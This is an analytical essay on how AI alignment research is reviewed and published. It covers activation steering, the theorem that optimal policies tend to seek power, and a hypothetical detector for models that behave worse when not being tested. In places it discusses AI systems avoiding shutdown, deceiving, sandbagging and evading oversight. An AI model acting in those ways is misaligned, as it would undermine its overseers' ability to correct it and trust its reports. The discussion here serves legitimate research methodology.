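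The method can still be useful. The comparisons show that steering gives moderate control with little loss of fluency, and that other methods sometimes control the text more strongly. Readers couldn't have learned this from the striking examples in the forum post.

### What later tests found

Another version of the idea had more success at a conference. Rimsky, Gabrieli, Turner and colleagues published *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a large conference on language processing. They average the difference in activations over many pairs of examples instead of using a single pair, so the vector depends less on the quirks of two prompts.

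They also took measurements that were missing from the forum post. They steered a chat model on behaviours of direct interest to alignment, such as sycophancy, hallucination and resistance to being shut down. They tested the vectors on questions they hadn't used to construct them, checked whether steering affected scores on a standard test of general knowledge, and compared steering with system prompts and finetuning. Steering often had a further effect when added to these methods. This result is more useful to a developer who already uses a system prompt than a comparison with no intervention.

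A method can improve the average score and still fail on many inputs. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) found that the effect of these vectors varied widely from one input to another. For some behaviours, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on nearly half of the inputs. If half of the answers move 4 points towards the desired behaviour and the other half move 2 points away from it, the average still improves by 1 point, and a paper that reports only the average will describe the method as working. Some of the apparent steering also came from irrelevant features of the test, such as whether the desired answer was labelled A or B. The researchers found these problems by looking at individual inputs and rearranging the answers, and another baseline wouldn't have revealed either one.

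AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, was the most direct test of the demand for baselines. In it, models from Google's Gemma 2 family must follow an instruction while working in a given concept. An AI judge scores each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall. Averaged over the models and layers tested, asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.89, while a steering vector computed from the average difference between texts with and without the concept scored about 0.24. Finetuning methods also did much better than that vector.

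This vector is related to Activation Addition but is not the same method, and a language model was again the judge. But prompting was both the easiest baseline to run and the strongest, and the gap is so large that a reviewer in 2023 would have been right to ask for a fair comparison with it on a model that follows instructions.

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), by some of the same researchers, introduced a better way to train steering vectors and reported that it came substantially closer to the performance of prompting. When used to suppress a concept, the method also withstood attacks that defeated the equivalent instruction in a prompt. That robustness may matter more for alignment than the average score, because a user's message can override an instruction in the prompt but can't remove a vector added to the model's activations.

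### Why a demonstration can come first

If conferences had required steering to beat prompting from the start, researchers might have dropped it before anyone found where it had an advantage. A new method competes with older ones that many people have spent years improving. Early results also draw in people who can improve a method or find its flaws.

One reader of the forum post wondered whether subtracting "Hate" was necessary, and compared text generated with the "Love" minus "Hate" vector to text generated with "Love" alone, without knowing which was which. The reader judged the text from "Love" alone more loving 15 times and the text from the pair more loving 12 times, and found each more coherent 13 times. With so few trials the two are indistinguishable, which suggests that subtracting "Hate" may add little in this case. Turner replied that pairs had worked better in early testing,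 but that he had no experiment to cite. A reviewer would call the reader's test an ablation, meaning a comparison with part of the method removed. It required no rival methods and very little computing.

Another reader combined 56 additions to steer a small version of GPT-2 into writing something that looked like French, but the text was nonsense. The reader then gave the unsteered model a prompt in French, and it drifted into a mixture of French and Spanish. The model couldn't write French even without steering, so the poor grammar was not evidence against the method.

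All of this happened on a forum, which weakens the case for publishing such work at a conference before it has baselines. Many conference readers will assume a published method is worth using.

Whether reviewers should require a missing comparison depends largely on how much work it would take. Reimplementing several rival methods can take weeks, and reviewers shouldn't require it of authors who claim only that a surprising effect exists. Writing a good prompt takes minutes, so there is little excuse for omitting a prompting baseline. Reviewers should also be willing to accept a paper whose method loses to a baseline, if it reports the loss and explains why the method is still interesting. For example, steering might do worse than prompting on cooperative models but better on a model that ignores instructions, and authors who care about the second case should design their test for it.

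How a paper words its claim matters as much as its experiments. The claim that "adding the difference between two prompts changes what a model writes about" needs a comparison with the unsteered model and perhaps with a random vector, while a claim of "state of the art" needs a comparison with every serious competing method, on the same model and with equal tuning effort. Turner and colleagues strengthened their claim more than they strengthened their evidence.

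### Comparisons for a demonstration of failure

Many alignment papers show that a model deceives, sabotages a task or pursues the wrong goal, without proposing a method. Reviewers can reasonably ask these papers for baselines even though there is no score to beat. The papers still have to rule out more mundane explanations for the behavior, and each explanation needs its own comparison.

| Claimed failure | Duller explanation | Comparison that could rule it out |
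|---|---|---|
| A certain kind of training made the model deceptive | It behaved that way already, or any further training would have done the same | The model before training, and a copy trained equally long on harmless data |
| The model deliberately does badly at a task | It can't do the task | The same task with no reason to do badly |
| The model refuses harmful tasks because it is safe | It tries and fails | Harmless tasks of equal difficulty |
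| A vector in the model represents deception | Any large disturbance would change the behaviour | A random vector of the same length |

The third explanation is a real danger in tests of agents. Jin quotes an AI-written review of the web benchmark with 250 harmful tasks. According to that review, most models most often attempted the harmful task and failed for technical reasons, which happened in 77.4% of cases for a Llama model and 73.3% for a Qwen model. If these figures are right, a low rate of completed harm mostly reflects incompetence, and a more capable model that was equally willing to attempt the tasks would do more damage. An agent that completes 15% of the harmful tasks is showing almost no restraint if it completes only 16% of equally difficult harmless ones, but it probably is showing restraint if it completes 80% of them.

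Koch and colleagues drew the same distinction in CoinRun when they counted failures of capability separately from failures of objective.

Authors also need enough runs for the difference to be convincing. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4 of 100 runs when it has a reason to, and in none of 100 runs when it doesn't. If the reason made no difference, all four cases would still occur in the runs with the reason about 6% of the time. With six cases, the figure drops to 1.4%. Dividing the runs into categories makes the problem worse. The web benchmark's 250 tasks cover five kinds of harm on four websites, or about 12 tasks for each combination. An agent that completes 3 of 12 has a rate of 25%, plus or minus roughly 25 points, so the authors can't say much about which kind of harm is most common on each site.

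A single verified case is enough for a paper that claims only that a failure is possible. One transcript in which a model plainly lies about what it has done shows that models can do this, provided the authors publish the whole transcript and the instructions that produced it. They should also report how many attempts they made before finding it, because one case in ten attempts and one in ten thousand call for very different responses.

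The group with the detector needs to support both kinds of claim. To show that models behave worse when nobody is testing them, it needs to run the same requests with and without signs of a test, and have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts. To show that the detector is worth using, it should compare it with the word search, with asking the model directly whether it has misbehaved, and with a simple classifier trained on the text of the answers. If one of these does as well as the detector, it is much better for the group to find out before submitting the paper.

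## Proving a formal claim and showing that it matters

A theorem doesn't need baselines or repeated experimental runs to support it, because a reviewer can check the proof line by line. This makes proof an attractive answer to the objection that a concern is speculative. But a theorem describes a mathematical model, and someone still has to judge whether that model resembles the systems people build.

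NeurIPS published *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which proves a formal version of alignment's long-standing worry that AI systems will seek power. Turner still thinks the mathematics is correct but has changed his mind about what it is useful for.

### Turning the worry into a count

In 2008 Steve Omohundro conjectured that advanced AI systems would try to gain power whatever their final goals were. A system that makes paperclips and one that makes people look happy would both do better with more computers and worse if someone switched them off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. Means such as survival and resources help with many goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

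Sceptics thought this projected human instincts onto machines. In a public debate in 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador said that killing all humans would be the best strategy in almost no scenarios. Turner noticed that Zador, like Omohundro, was reasoning about how many goals favour an action, which someone could count with a precise model.

Turner used a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. In Pac-Man, for example, the state is everything on the screen. A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy chooses an action in every state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more discounted reward.

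In a 2019 forum post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner illustrated the idea with an agent that can either eat candy or wait. If it waits, it can then choose between eating chocolate and hugging a friend. Candy, chocolate and hug are final states: once the agent reaches one, it stays there forever and collects that state's reward at every step.

Suppose candy is worth 0.8, waiting 0.1, chocolate nothing and the hug 1. Averaged over the future with the discount applied, candy earns 0.8 per step, while waiting for the hug earns 0.1 × (1 − γ) + γ. Waiting is better when γ is above about 0.78. As γ approaches 1, the single step of waiting stops mattering and the agent simply heads for the best final state. There are six ways to distribute rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 among the final states:

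| Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Best first action for a patient agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Eat candy |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Eat candy |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Wait |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Wait |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Wait |

Waiting is best in four of the six cases because it keeps two of the three final states reachable. None of the reward functions rewards the agent for having options. If one of a thousand final states is "switched off" and the rewards are random, switching off is best for only one reward function in a thousand.

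### Defining power and proving the general case

Turner and his co-authors define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), as the preprint of the same paper is dated, give the formula

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

where V(s, γ) is the most discounted reward the agent can earn from state s under reward function R. The average is over many reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets the reward for its current state whatever it does, and the fraction in front converts a total into an amount per step. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best of n options is worth n / (n + 1) on average. The candy state has one option and a power of 1/2, while the waiting state has two and a power of 2/3. Waiting therefore seeks power, in the paper's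 sense that it leads to a state with more of it.

It is not true by definition that optimal policies seek power. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues construct an environment where one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

The general proof relies on swapping rewards. For any reward function under which candy is the best final state, swapping the rewards for candy and the hug makes waiting the best action. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so at least as many reward functions favour waiting as favour candy. The proof requires no assumption about which rewards are likely.

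Turner and colleagues extend this to larger environments, including some with chance events. They describe each long-run outcome by the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state. Their main theorem compares two sets of outcomes. It applies if some way of swapping states in pairs turns every outcome in the smaller set into one in the larger set, and if no outcome in either set shares a state with an outcome outside both sets. For an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, most reward functions then favour the larger set. Shutdown is a single outcome that the agent can't leave, so optimal policies tend to avoid it if other such outcomes are available.

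"Most" is weaker here than in ordinary English. It means only that at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one, so a tie would satisfy it. The authors also leave open whether an environment with a million suitable relabellings creates a stronger incentive than one with a single relabelling.

### How the claim changed between versions

The original forum post claimed more than the theorem supports. Turner claimed without conditions that optimal policies tend to seek power, partly because he had misinterpreted one of his own results. Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah pointed out the error, and Turner amended the post. Shah is also a co-author of the published paper.

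By the sixth version of the preprint, the authors had given conditions under which the claim holds, but their theorems generally assumed that every state draws its reward independently from the same distribution. Real tasks rarely fit this assumption; a delivery robot's rewards, for example, are concentrated at a few addresses. In the seventh version, from June 2021, the authors used the swapping argument to remove the assumption, so the theorems also applied to single reward functions and their rearrangements, not only to random ones.

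The claim about resources became weaker as the preprint was revised. The second version cited a numbered theorem for the statement that optimal, far-sighted agents will usually acquire resources. The seventh version instead conjectured, extrapolating from the results, that such agents tend to accumulate resources. The published theorem is about keeping options and final states reachable, so an author who cites the paper for the claim that AI systems will hoard computers or money is relying on the conjecture.

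The abstract became more careful too. In the seventh version, Turner and colleagues wrote that for most prior beliefs about an agent's reward function, "one should expect" optimal policies to seek power, which is a claim about what readers should believe about agents. In the published abstract, they wrote instead that most reward functions make it optimal to seek power. This is a claim about reward functions and is closer to what they proved. The published abstract is also polite to sceptics. In it, some researchers "speculate" that intelligent agents would seek power, while others "point out" that these agents need not have human-like instincts. Turner and colleagues offer to clarify "this discussion", where Turner's post had referred to a debate. A sceptical reviewer could accept all of this without conceding that AI is dangerous.

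### What the theorem leaves out

Bostrom's thesis covers several means that agents with different goals might share. The theorem mainly addresses one of them, avoiding states that the agent can't leave. One forum reader, who had spent more than 40 hours on the paper and its earlier versions, argued that nobody should cite it as a formal proof of a core alignment argument, even if a conference accepted it. The reader worried that the title suggested such a proof, and a prominent critic of arguments about AI risk seemed to have read an earlier version that way. Turner disagreed with most of the criticisms. He accepted that the paper shouldn't be cited as such a proof but thought the warning was no longer needed, because the new version was hedged more carefully than most research. The paper describes power-seeking as one instance of the thesis and warns that the results don't prove that superintelligent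 systems will seek power.

The same reader complained that the paper had about 19 non-trivial definitions and no simple description of the environments it covered. Another reader thought they were easy to describe as environments where some action leads to more kinds of long-run behaviour than another. That summarises the idea fairly, but the exact condition is stricter. Turner and colleagues apply the theorem to Pac-Man, where touching a ghost leads to one frozen "game over" screen and avoiding it leaves thousands of other outcomes. The critical reader asked what happens if a ghost moves at random. After touching a ghost, the agent spends all its time in one state, but if it escapes, every policy might lead to a mixture of final screens, such as a 60% chance of one and a 40% chance of another. The condition then fails, because relabelling states can't turn 100% in one state into a 60–40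 split. Most reward functions may still favour escaping, but this theorem doesn't prove it.

The reader's other example resembles a one-way street. Suppose the street has five parking places, the car can stop at any of them, and the last represents shutdown. Staying at the first place keeps every option open, yet four out of five reward functions favour driving on, because the best place is usually further along. At the second and third places, too, most reward functions that bring the car there favour going further. Turner replied that most reward functions still lead the car to stop before the last place, as his theorem predicts. Both were right. The theorem is better at predicting where optimal agents end up than at predicting each action along the way, but readers could easily take "tend to seek power" as a claim about each action.

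John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought the definition of power was basically correct but objected to the choice of model. A Markov decision process treats the whole world as a single state with no parts, so it is hard to express that an agent controls some things and not others, or that two agents compete for the same resource. Wentworth suggested starting from a world with structure. In a strategy game, for example, players can build or destroy almost anything over time, but a few resource counts limit what they can do later, so players with different aims compete for those resources. Turner began his reply by conceding that Wentworth was right. The model's limitation helps explain why the paper's claim about resources is a conjecture. The published paper also acknowledges that nobody yet understands formally whether seeking power tends to disempower other agents, which is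 the part of the worry that matters most to people.

### A correct proof about a different kind of agent

In May 2023, about three and a half years after the paper first appeared, Turner added a note to the top of his forum post. He called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", and warned that it gave a cripplingly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. He later said he would add the warning to related posts.

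He objects that the theorem concerns policies that are optimal for a reward function, while developers use rewards to adjust a network during training. The resulting network need not try to maximise the reward, or even represent it. For example, the CoinRun agent learned to run to the right, although an optimal policy for its reward would have collected the coin wherever it was. The number of reward functions that favour an action therefore doesn't show how many trained networks would take it.

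The post already listed this gap, that learned policies are rarely optimal, among its limitations, and the published paper repeats the point. Turner had also argued that the result should worry people anyway. He wrote that someone with good formal reasons to think that typing random strings usually blows up a computer wouldn't feel safe merely because they planned to type a thesis. They would stop typing until they understood what caused the explosions. The analogy is persuasive only if training resembles typing in that whatever makes random strings dangerous might also make deliberate ones dangerous. By 2023 Turner no longer thought that reward functions related to trained systems in the way the argument needed.

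A second gap lies between arbitrary reward functions and the ones that developers choose. The theorem counts all rearrangements of a set of rewards, but developers don't choose among them at random. A company that wants its system to accept shutdown will try to choose one of the few arrangements that favour it. Turner and colleagues recognise this and reply that such arrangements may be hard to specify. That is plausible and may be the main reason for concern, but it needs separate evidence.

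The count also depends on how someone describes the environment. If the candy came in two flavours and the agent could choose either, each first action would lead to two final states, and random rewards would favour waiting only half the time. Turner's answer to this kind of problem was that no reasonable model would have most agents agreeing to be deactivated, at least if it represents deactivation as a single state. That seems fairly safe for shutdown, but an author would have to defend the description of "cooperate with people" or "acquire money" before the count meant much.

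Readers who accept the model can still draw opposite conclusions from it. One forum reader suggested describing the result as proof that optimal agents tend to avoid irreversible changes, which sounds reassuring. Turner replied that agents which keep their options open still eventually use them up. The reader then imagined an environment with one reversible branch, where the reassuring description might fit better. Both agreed that people shouldn't change their views too much because of the formal result, though Turner's reason was again that it concerned optimal policies.

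The paper still had value as a formal argument. Another reader of the post believed that other AI researchers had not engaged with the worry because they had nothing rigorous to build on or criticise, and that even a fatally flawed formalism would be progress if people could find the flaw. Because Turner had written the model down, Wentworth could object to its lack of parts. The objection to optimal policies is also much more precise than "this is speculative". A follow-up for NeurIPS 2022, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, moved away from optimal policies and, according to Turner's note, treated reward functions more realistically.

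### How far conference review can test relevance

Reviewers can usually settle whether a proof is valid, given enough time, but the proofs in this paper are in an appendix, which current NeurIPS rules allow reviewers to skip. Relevance is partly a matter of soundness and partly of significance, and reviewers can't check it line by line.

A reviewer could also recommend this paper without endorsing its application to AI risk. Reinforcement learning researchers routinely study optimal policies in finite Markov decision processes, so they would find the assumptions ordinary. The paper also lists contributions to that theory and presents them as useful in their own right. The doubtful step is the one from the theorem to future AI systems, which the paper labels a conjecture. Acceptance is therefore good evidence that the reviewers found the mathematics sound and interesting, but weak evidence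 that they thought trained systems would behave this way.

In a comment that appears to date from around the start of 2021, Turner wrote that an earlier submission to NeurIPS had received two extremely positive reviews and one very negative one. The negative review had identified real shortcomings, which he said he had since fixed. He didn't specify them, so it is unclear from his account whether the reviewer objected to the proofs, the presentation or the model. He also planned to wait until the work had passed peer review before sending the arguments to sceptics such as Yann LeCun. That was sensible if the sceptics doubted the mathematics, but acceptance would give them little reason to change their minds if they doubted that real systems resemble optimal policies.

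The most damaging criticisms of the application in this case came from forum readers and from Turner himself, some of them well after publication. It would be unfair to expect a few busy reviewers to do the same work, but they could ask authors which assumption is most important for connecting the theorem to a real system, and what would happen to the conclusion if it were false. For this paper, the answer would have been the assumption that the policy is optimal. One appendix relaxes this assumption in the definition of power, so that an agent that knows of only three out of five final states has less power than one that knows of all five, but the theorem about what agents tend to do still assumes optimal policies.

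Authors can sometimes test the connecting assumption. Suppose the group with the detector proves that no model can evade it as long as the activations behind good and bad answers differ by at least a certain distance. Even a correct proof would be of little use if the activations in trained models rarely differ by that much, so the group can measure how often they do. If 70% of the bad answers in its models meet the condition, the theorem covers those, and the group needs an experiment to test the detector on the other 30%. Turner and his co-authors could not make a comparable measurement on superintelligent agents, but they could have trained ordinary agents in small environments and checked how often the learned policies kept their options open.

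## Answering the reviews and deciding where to send the paper next

The reviews of the detector paper will probably contain more objections than the group can answer well. ICML allows 5,000 characters for a reply, or roughly 800 words, enough for a new result or two and some short answers. The group has to work out which objections could still get the paper rejected. If ICML does reject it, the group must decide whether to try another conference or a different kind of venue.

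### Sorting the objections

Jin's labels for how area chairs treated concerns after the rebuttal are also useful for planning one. An unresolved concern was still open but, unlike a decisive one, wasn't a reason for rejection. An accepted limitation was real, but the chair considered it tolerable. A dismissed concern was one the chair disregarded.

Across the 48 papers, area chairs considered 170 of the 670 concerns resolved, or about one in four. That is more than twice the number of decisive concerns. The share resolved only roughly measures how often rebuttals succeed, because a chair may drop a concern without mentioning it, or settle one by reading the paper more carefully than the reviewer did.

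Jin found no fix in the paper for 40 of the 170 resolved concerns, but some of these are probably cases where the authors had no chance to publish the fix, rather than broken promises. Jin checked the final version only for accepted papers. For rejected papers, Jin checked the original submission, which can't contain later changes.

Suppose the reviewers of the detector paper raise seven concerns. The group can't know how the chair will label them, but it can guess the label each would get without a reply and what might change it.

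| Concern | Likely label without a reply | What to send | Label to aim for |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparison with simply asking the model whether it misbehaved | Decisive | The comparison, on the same answers | Resolved |
| The detector may respond to the wording of the test prompts | Decisive | Results on reworded prompts | Resolved |
| An older anomaly detector already does this | Decisive | The first step at which the two procedures differ, and the older method's score | Dismissed |
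| The danger is speculative | Unresolved | The experiment in which a current model behaves worse outside tests | Resolved |
| The experiments cover only two models | Unresolved | A third, smaller model and a narrower claim | Accepted limitation |
| Only the developer can use the detector, because it needs the model's activations | Unresolved | The threat model, in which the developer is the user | Recast as a feature |
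| Two figures are hard to read | Not mentioned | One sentence | Not mentioned |

Most of the 800 words should go to the missing comparison, the prompts and the older detector. If asking the model directly catches 60% of the bad answers and the detector catches 90%, with the same number of false alarms, the first sentence of the reply should give those numbers. If the detector's score falls from 90% to 65% on reworded prompts, the group should report the fall and claim less, because otherwise it would be defending a claim it knows to be wrong. The chair might accept the fall as a limitation or reject the paper for it.

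Reviewers often describe the same problem in different words, so it helps to merge their complaints first. Jin matched human concerns with AI-written ones, counting two as the same if fixing one would fix the other. In 59% of the matching errors, one concern combined the other complaint with additional demands. Authors can easily make the same mistake when merging complaints. If a reviewer asks for "more models, including some trained to evade the detector", adding a third ordinary model answers only one of the two requests.

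### How much a reply can change

Older evidence suggests expecting only modest gains from a response. In *Does My Rebuttal Matter?*, Gao, Eger and colleagues (2019) studied over 4,000 reviews and about 1,200 author responses from the 2018 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The responses had a statistically significant but marginal influence on final scores, especially for borderline papers. A reviewer's final score depended mostly on their first score and how far it was from the other reviewers' first scores. If one reviewer gives a 2 and the others give a 4 and a 5, the first reviewer may well raise their score whatever the authors write.

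This complicates the finding that ratings changed for more than half of the papers during the ICLR 2025 discussion. Reviewers read each other's reviews as well as the authors' replies, so a changed score doesn't show that the reply was persuasive. But Gao and colleagues studied one language-processing conference eight years ago and predicted scores. An area chair who weighs the arguments themselves might give a good reply more weight than the scores suggest.

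The quality of the exchange also depends on the reviewers. In its survey of AI tools for peer review, the Alignment Journal, a new venue for alignment research, describes a randomised experiment at ICLR 2025. An AI system read more than 20,000 reviews and privately suggested improvements to reviewers, for example when a comment was vague or the paper already answered it. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews. Those who received suggestions also wrote longer and more substantive comments during the rebuttal. This suggests that some unproductive exchanges begin with a vague review, though it doesn't show that decisions improved. When a reviewer writes only that the evaluation is "unconvincing", researchers can state their best guess at the missing experiment, give the result, and ask whether the reviewer meant something else.

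The area chair may not have time to read the paper closely, so the reply should make sense to someone who hasn't read it. The reply should also name the concern it answers, since a chair who sees that it resolves the decisive objection can say so in the meta-review, even if the reviewer never responds.

### Choosing the next venue

After a rejection, the first question is whether the group can fix what the chair objected to. If the decisive concern was a missing comparison, the best choice is usually to run the comparison and submit to another main track. If the chair thought a conceptual argument didn't belong at the conference, more experiments may not help, but a different venue might.

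| Route | What reviewers judge | Speed | Who sees the reviews | What acceptance tells outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another main track | Soundness, presentation, significance and originality | About three months, at fixed deadlines | Varies; ICLR publishes them even after rejection | General machine learning reviewers found the work good enough |
| Position track | The importance of the position and the support for it | The conference's timetable | Varies | The argument deserves discussion |
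| Workshop | Relevance and promise, often in a light review | Often weeks | Usually only authors and organisers | Specialists found it interesting |
| Journal | Correctness and depth, often over several rounds | Often many months, but usually with no deadline | Usually only authors and editors | Selected reviewers checked it in detail |
| Forum alone | Whatever readers choose to discuss | Hours or days | Everyone | Very little, unless they know the readers |

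A paper that ICLR rejects on December 9 can go to ICML by January 22, which leaves 44 days for revision. Sending it unchanged is unlikely to succeed, since in the NeurIPS experiment a second committee accepted only about 18% of the papers that the first had rejected. New reviewers also won't know what the authors promised the old ones, so the authors should move every result from their rebuttal into the paper, near the claim it supports. ICLR keeps the reviews and author names of rejected papers public, so an ICML reviewer can find the earlier objections and check whether the authors dealt with them.

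ICML opened its position track in 2024 and NeurIPS followed in 2025. A reviewer can recommend a position paper while disagreeing with it, which removes one obstacle for authors defending a forecast. ICML's 2025 call also required a discussion of opposing views. Ngo and colleagues' paper on misalignment would fit such a track well, but the detector paper would not, because its main contribution is a method. The group could still write a separate position paper arguing, say, that developers should assume models can recognise tests. Such a paper could also go to the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, whose *Call for Papers* lists position papers among the articles it accepts.

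For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) created a special track on AI alignment. *Alignment*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reproduces part of the call, which covers research on the risks of more capable AI systems and ways to reduce them. Its list of topics starts with value alignment and reward modelling. Reviewers on such a track should need less persuading that the subject matters, but they can still reject a paper for weak evidence. AAAI may not repeat the track every year, so authors should check the current call before planning to submit to it.

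According to the Alignment Journal, AAAI-26 also gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review, with no score or recommendation. In 5,834 survey responses, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures of quality, and much better at finding technical errors. But the AI reviews were weak on novelty and significance, on which reviewers often fault alignment papers, and only 13.8% of reviewers said that the AI review had changed their evaluation. Authors therefore have good reason to take a claimed error in an AI review seriously and to worry less about its judgement of importance.

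Workshops are a good place to find out what specialists in a neighbouring field think of an unfinished idea. Authors can usually revise the paper and publish it at a conference or in a journal later. The Alignment Journal complains that workshops filter poorly for quality, are expensive to attend, and don't provide the formal publications that researchers need for their careers. These are fair objections to publishing only at a workshop, but they matter less when the authors plan to publish the paper elsewhere later.

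Some of the difference between conferences and journals is disappearing. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) announced on October 29 that it would accept papers throughout the year instead of at one annual deadline. Its editors say that when a conference assigns all reviewers at once, it ends up choosing them by availability rather than expertise. Editors who know the topic will now choose the reviewers. Authors whose papers are accepted by about May 2027 will present them at the next Reinforcement Learning Conference. Work like the CoinRun experiments or the theorem about power-seeking could therefore get expert reviewers and still reach a conference audience.

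### Whether conference publication is worth the effort

Some alignment researchers would skip all of these venues. The founders of the Alignment Forum wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested heavily in a conference or a journal. They expected an online forum to review work faster and more comprehensively (quoted in Pablo, 2022, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum).

David Krueger, an academic who co-wrote the goal misgeneralization paper, urged alignment researchers to write more clearly and to publish in academic venues, where people outside their circle could read, check and build on the work. He also suggested, cynically by his own account, that not publishing protects researchers from competition, because newcomers have to ask them about the subject and nobody with more experience makes their work obsolete.

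Forum readers objected most strongly to this last suggestion. One pointed out that anyone can follow a link to a post, which is often easier to read than a paper. Another thought that unpublished authors were more exposed, because someone else could take the idea and get the citations. Krueger answered that he meant only that people's choices protected them from competition, not that they wanted this protection. A simpler explanation for those choices is that formatting a paper and arguing with reviewers is tedious, and people easily convince themselves that tedious work isn't worth doing.

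The more serious disagreement was about how much useful research would be lost to conference publication. One researcher, who had worked on alignment full-time for two years without publishing a peer-reviewed paper on it, estimated that publishing at conferences would cut the useful research from some projects by at least half. The loss would be greatest if researchers chose different problems because they expected to be reviewed. Someone who needs a result by January may prefer a problem with an existing benchmark to a more important one that nobody knows how to measure. The researcher also feared that academic incentives would lead people to exaggerate their results or split them into too many papers.

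A defender of publishing replied that researchers who weigh the effort of publishing only against their own progress will publish too little, because most of the benefit goes to other people. The defender added that researchers can easily mistake their work for progress when a reviewer would quickly have shown that it repeats something older.

A rough calculation helps to show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose two members of the group each spend four weeks turning a post into a submission and answering reviews, or eight weeks in total. If the paper leads a doctoral student elsewhere to spend a year on the problem, the field gains about 52 weeks of work. The expected gain then equals the time spent when the chance of attracting such a student is 8/52, or about 15%. That chance seems quite possible for an experiment on language models but optimistic for a loose argument about future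 agents, and the eight weeks could easily become sixteen. The calculation also counts all weeks equally, whereas the researcher who objected would say that a week from someone who already understands the problem is worth more.

Participants also disagreed about the quality of feedback. A neuroscientist who had moved to forum publishing found the feedback much better than at journals, because experts discuss journal articles in private but comment on posts in public. The researcher who hadn't published described reading a peer-reviewed neuroscience paper in detail and contacting its author, who replied that perhaps no one else had done so except close collaborators and the referees. But popular posts attract most of the comments, and an unknown author may get none. A conference guarantees a few readers, even if they are in a hurry.

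The defender of publishing recommended that researchers who have never published in a reviewed venue do so at least once. That seems right, since they can't judge the effort or the benefit well until they have tried. After that, it makes more sense to decide project by project. A carefully written preprint is a reasonable compromise when the group wants academic readers but can't spare time for the reviews, as long as it explains how the result relates to earlier ones. Moderators of preprint servers have rejected forum posts that authors had merely reformatted.

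### A journal for alignment research

In 2026 a group of researchers announced the Alignment Journal, which is meant to combine a forum's speed with more careful review. Its managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, argue that traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the alignment literature, while machine learning conferences overemphasize short-term capabilities and rely on rushed reviewers. Forums are fast, they say, but only the most popular posts get deep expert attention. The founders have an obvious interest in finding gaps in existing venues, but the Reinforcement Learning Journal's editors made a similar complaint about conference reviewing without any special concern for alignment.

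The Alignment Journal has a narrower scope than its name suggests. Its editors want work whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", such as a theorem, a protocol with an analysed guarantee, or a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong. They also welcome experiments that support or test such a claim, and rigorous studies of misalignment in the most capable AI systems. They will decline benchmark papers without review, and will usually decline attack and defence papers that don't engage with theory, as well as interpretability papers that describe a model's internals but make no formal claim about what readers can conclude from them.

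Many of the papers that conference reviewers criticised for weak evaluation therefore couldn't simply move to the journal. The journal would probably reject both benchmarks in Jin's sample that conferences accepted as spotlights, and the tests of activation steering would need a stronger theoretical claim. The theorem about power-seeking fits the journal's scope well. The detector paper would probably fail as an ordinary method paper, but it might qualify if the group built it around a proof that no model can evade the detector under stated conditions.

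Editors and reviewers will judge papers on correctness, insight and value. The journal doesn't always require strict novelty and is willing to publish insightful synthesis or translation between fields. That should help authors whose idea has an older name in machine learning. The standard for value is demanding, though, because the paper should be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now. Authors must also make caveats as prominent as their seriousness deserves, in the abstract if necessary. Under this rule, Burns and colleagues would have had to state their main caveat in the paper instead of leaving it to the companion post.

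The most unusual feature is the reviewer abstract, which the journal now calls a review summary. One reviewer writes a few paragraphs to help readers decide whether to read the paper, and these include its weaknesses and its relation to earlier work. The authors don't have to endorse this text, but they can withdraw the paper if they and the editors can't agree on the wording. The organisers tried the idea on the proceedings of a small conference, ODYSSEY, and had very little conflict with authors. In one example, a reviewer recommended a paper on decision theory to people interested in that theory, but warned that it relied on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for surprising mathematics might be disappointed.

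Such a text could prevent some of the misunderstandings that followed the power-seeking paper, since readers would have learned at once that the theorem covers only optimal policies. Conferences accept or reject papers, and even a public meta-review mainly justifies that decision. The risk is that a reviewer who wants to stay on good terms with the authors will soften the criticism, especially because authors can threaten to withdraw the paper.

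The journal pays its reviewers. The Alignment Journal's sample scheme starts with $100 plus $20 per page, doubles that for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week before a four-week deadline and $300 for writing the abstract. A reviewer of a 20-page paper who finishes a week early earns $600 for a standard review. An excellent review two weeks early, with the abstract, earns

2 × ($100 + 20 × $20) + 2 × $100 + $300 = $1,500.

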